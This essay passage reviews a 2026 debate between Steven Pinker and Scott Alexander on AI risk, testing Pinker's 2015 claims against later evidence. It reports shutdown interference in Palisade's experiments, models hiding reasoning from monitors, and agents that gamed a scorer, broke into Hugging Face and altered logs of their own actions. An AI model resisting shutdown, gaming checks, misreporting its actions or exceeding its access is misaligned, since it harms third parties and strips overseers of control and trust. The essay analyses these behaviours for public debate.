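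The distinction is sound, though it doesn't cover everything Pinker has written. His four steps about intelligence and motives address ideas, but his remarks about alpha males and "female lines" are claims about why certain people hold a belief. Those remarks don't insult Alexander, whom Pinker didn't name.

Such explanations are easy to invent, as Alexander showed in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), a post on his earlier blog aimed at another writer. The post includes a parody that explains why physicists believe in black holes. In the parody, superstar physicists help science departments suck up money that should go to the humanities, so they imagine stars that suck up everything around them. The story sounds plausible, but black holes exist. Pinker's diagnosis of projection has the same weakness if he uses it as evidence that the fear is mistaken,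 though his four steps don't depend on it.

Alexander (2026) replied on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He agreed that live debates are bad for finding the truth but said that finding it had never been his purpose. He considered Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and wanted to read it back to him on a stage, asking "Really?" after each sentence. But first he addressed the four arguments he counted in the letter.

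The first concerns the meaning of intelligence. Pinker had written that doom scenarios treat intelligence as a quantity of power that can be extrapolated from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. He said any real intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander answers that his case doesn't depend on the idea of intelligence Pinker criticizes. He says GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, GPT-9 will be more intelligent again, and at some point the models will surpass people. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no good argument for expecting that to happen just below the human level.

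Alexander is right that we can compare the intelligence of two systems without treating intelligence as an elixir. If one system does better than another at nearly every task, it makes sense to call it more intelligent, even if both are collections of gadgets and no single number measures them. A superintelligence could be a collection of very good gadgets, and it wouldn't have to know everything.

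Pinker's point about observation and experiment holds up better. It suggests that a machine would make slower progress in a field like medicine than in mathematics, where it can check most of its work by computation. The philosopher Dan Williams counts Pinker among the "responsible" sceptics, who take AI's rapid progress seriously. Even so, Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, concludes that the sceptics' arguments show at most that superintelligence will come more slowly, or be less powerful, than those predicting it expect. That seems right about the argument from experiment. The argument about motives would be a stronger objection if it were sound, since it would apply to a superintelligence of any power.

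Alexander also defends general intelligence directly. He notes that Pinker himself has written well about *g* in humans, and that researchers have found similar patterns in rats, other primates and birds. He says the AI models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in those skills. This correlation doesn't refute the gadget theory, because newer models usually have more computing power and more data, which would improve many separate skills at once. But why the skills improve together hardly matters for forecasting what AI will be able to do.

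Alexander's letter also covers Pinker's record of doubting language models, starting with GPT-2 in 2019. In 2022 Alexander predicted that larger models would solve the simple sums that Marcus had given as examples of GPT-2 and GPT-3's mistakes, such as how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then adds another. GPT-4 got them right. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that models couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and said of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially".

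Alexander overstates the case a little when he says that Pinker seemed at each stage to find further progress implausible, since Pinker's "Perhaps, though I doubt it" is a hedged forecast. The forecast was still wrong, and so was the reasoning behind it, because larger models stopped making the blunders that Pinker had attributed to the lack of a model of the world. These mistakes weaken his assurance that AI would improve slowly enough for engineers to keep up, but they don't affect the argument about motives.

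### Pinker's long answer

Pinker's next reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), was an essay of about fifty pages published on 23 November. Its title comes from Tom Lehrer's 1959 song about nuclear war, and its first heading, "Really? Really?", comes from Alexander's taunt.

He opens with *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of its two endings, a superintelligent AI waits until people believe that alignment is solved, cures most diseases, ends poverty, and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker says that 2027, which the scenario's writers had called the most likely year, was about six weeks away. But in the passage he quotes, the killings happen in mid-2030, not 2027.

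Pinker also objects to Alexander's odds of human extinction by AI, which he reports as between one in five and one in three. He calls such figures "moods with decimal points", according to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a parody that awards points to both men. The phrase sharpens his 2018 remark that a probability for an unprecedented event is only a readout of somebody's confidence. The objection works against false precision, but it applies equally to anyone confident that the risk is tiny.

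Robbins also describes a disagreement over AI's dependence on people for chips and electricity. Pinker regards this dependence as insurance against an apocalypse, as he did in 2019, while Alexander expects people to hand over control themselves. In *AI 2027*, the AI stops depending on people once it has covered the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, and only then kills them. Dependence gives a machine a reason to cooperate for as long as it lasts, so Pinker's defense depends heavily on whether companies and governments would let it end.

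Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, introduced a podcast interview with Pinker on 27 November by asking whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power. Pinker opens his essay with a scenario in which the AI needs no such desire. It kills people because they have become "too much of an impediment" to its expansion.

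## How do the 2015 claims compare with what AI systems have done since?

Events since 2015 bear on Pinker's claims about the economic incentive to build such machines, the pace of progress, the improvement of safeguards, and a machine's reasons for disabling those safeguards. The economic claim has held up worst. The claim about a machine's reasons is the hardest to judge, because both sides can cite the same incidents.

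### The economic motive

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times that of a year earlier, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The company's November filing also disclosed about $895 billion in spending commitments, mostly for computing power and infrastructure, which equals about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

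There is a large market for general problem-solving ability, which Pinker's forecast had to rule out. Anthropic sells general models that write software, analyse documents and answer questions on almost any subject, and customers pay more for the ones that reason better. Pinker could reply that this money pays for useful tools, not for a copy of a person, and that he always expected useful tools to pay for themselves, but his examples were devices that do one job.

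Pinker wrote of "sustained" motivation, so a crash that interrupted the work could still partly support him. Anthropic's growth over the previous quarter slowed from about 144% to about 47%, and the company went back to an operating loss. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) adds that $70 billion of the commitments falls due within twelve months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the latest rate. Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis had already called AI investment a speculative bubble, with revenues far behind valuations, in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025), which also disputes most of the case for existential risk. But even a bubble needs a lot of people who badly want to build the technology, and Pinker expected that this motivation would probably never appear.

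### The pace of progress

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. According to METR (2026), the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or slightly more than threefold growth a year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, or eightfold growth a year, and adds that some abilities were still improving exponentially when METR included much longer tasks in November 2026.

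These figures are hard to reconcile with Pinker's description of progress as "hype-defyingly slow". It is too early to say that his date was wrong, because 15 to 25 years from 2015 is 2030 to 2040. But if human-level AI did arrive in the 2030s, it would be an odd success for him, since he was making fun of a forecast that always put it the same distance away.

Two reanalyses give good reasons not to read the METR figures too literally. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier growth less impressive than it looked, but gives less reason to discount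 the recent growth on longer tasks. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. A model with an estimated horizon of 10 hours might then have a true horizon of anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

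AI's work inside companies also looks less impressive than its benchmark results. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared extrapolations of METR's measure with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He found that, at an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Models are weaker at judgment, too. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. This unevenness fits Pinker's later view of intelligence as a collection of gadgets, though it doesn't mean that progress has been slow.

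Pinker's answer to accidents relied on having time to learn from each deployment, and AI may now be shortening that time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. If the estimate is roughly right, engineers have about half as long to learn from each level of ability before the next one arrives, unless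 AI speeds up safety work as well.

### Safeguards and feedback

By El Louadi's account, feedback had been working much as Pinker expected. He wrote in November 2025 that standard techniques had cut the measured rate of catastrophic failures by orders of magnitude, year after year. He gave no figures, and he wrote this before the incidents of 2026.

Even a low failure rate can matter if a system acts often. Suppose a model faced 50 situations in which it had an incentive to break a restriction, with an independent 3% chance of breaking it each time. The chance of at least one breach would be 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%.

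Many people who build these systems are less confident than Pinker was. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026), Madison Mills of Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. She reports that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Her sources also said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a cover story for the people monitoring them, which would weaken the feedback that Pinker counts on. If models can detect when people are watching them, as Mills reports, good test results may not carry over to ordinary use. Pinker's example of cars offers a partial precedent. Volkswagen sold diesels that ran cleaner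 whenever their software detected an emissions test, though engineers had written that behavior into the software and could have removed it.

The sources are anonymous and the article gives no test results. Pinker could also say that holding back a dangerous model is the kind of caution he predicted. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed the training of a recent model to improve security, but added that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Still, Pinker had claimed that the common sense of a table-saw designer would be enough, and many of the engineers doing the work evidently disagree.

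Feedback also depends on somebody noticing and reporting the failure. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, gained unauthorised access to a data portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. OpenAI told the government twelve weeks later, in an email to a public inbox (Korman 2026, *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*). The government has found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's health records.

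Zack Korman thinks such ordinary security failures are the real danger. He argues that fear of an all-powerful "machine god" makes them worse, because it persuades laboratories that only alignment can protect people and that security controls are hardly worth the effort. His remedy, sound conventional engineering, is close to Pinker's. But he complains that the laboratories have neglected it, whereas Pinker had called it "bizarre" to think they would.

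### A reason to disable safeguards

*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of the nonprofit Palisade Research, tested Pinker's question about the off switch almost literally. The researchers gave models a simple task on a computer that was due to shut down before they finished. Several models sometimes interfered with the shutdown to finish the task, up to 97% of the time in some set-ups. Some did so even when instructed not to.

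Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined Palisade's early results in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They thought unclear instructions caused the interference, because the models had orders both to complete the task and to allow the shutdown. When they stated that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped interfering. Palisade also found that wording made a large difference, though explicit instructions did not always prevent interference in its experiments.

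This reply counts strongly against the idea that the models feared being switched off, since one clearer sentence would be unlikely to remove a fear of death. It counts much less against instrumental convergence. A machine that resists shutdown only to finish its task should stop resisting once its instructions give enough weight to allowing shutdown, as in the earlier example with the penalty. Pinker can fairly add that this was easy to do here.

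The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, was far more serious. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using many thousands of agents that it meant to keep apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Some also altered the records of their own actions, and the reasoning that METR read was about fooling the scorer, not people. OpenAI had never set up the check that the agents were most worried about.

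Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking another company. The agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, so there were early signs weeks before the attack. This may be the detail of the case that fits Pinker's account of feedback least well.

Pinker's account of motives holds up better. METR describes little that resembles a struggle for rank. One agent became an important coordinator, but mostly by handing out work. Others volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing but might help the rest. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined partly out of a general inclination to help their "peers". Their lack of a will to dominate did not stop them from getting around restrictions and breaking into another company's computers for the sake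 of a test score.

Pinker's critics predicted that a machine could do harm as a means to an unrelated goal, and attacking a company to learn about a scorer is a clear example. The agents' readiness to help peers fits the critics' theory less well, because an agent that ruins its own run has given up its assigned task. Training may simply have taught the models to cooperate and to seek high scores. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

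METR counted 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. Neither misunderstanding nor Pinker's "artificial stupidity" explains this well, because the agents could tell that the attack was wrong and joined anyway.

Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979 and teaches at Stanford, still rejects the larger fear. In an interview with Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, he called it "complete and absolute nonsense" that AI systems will come alive, realise that people exploit them and rise up. Pinker attacked this version of the fear in 2015, and nothing in these incidents suggests such resentment. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need to resent anyone to do so. Kaplan distinguishes agents from chatbots, which he compares to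 a dog that can bark but not bite, and he wants more attention to cybersecurity and product liability.

El Louadi went further in 2025, writing that nobody had observed AI systems with strategic awareness of their own. He thought their habit of flattering users was the opposite of "cold instrumental convergence". That argument was weak even then, because flattery can be a means to a better rating. His broader claim became harder to defend in 2026, when agents planned and coordinated an attack over several days. But their goal was a passing score, and no incident so far has shown an AI system trying to gain lasting control over human society.
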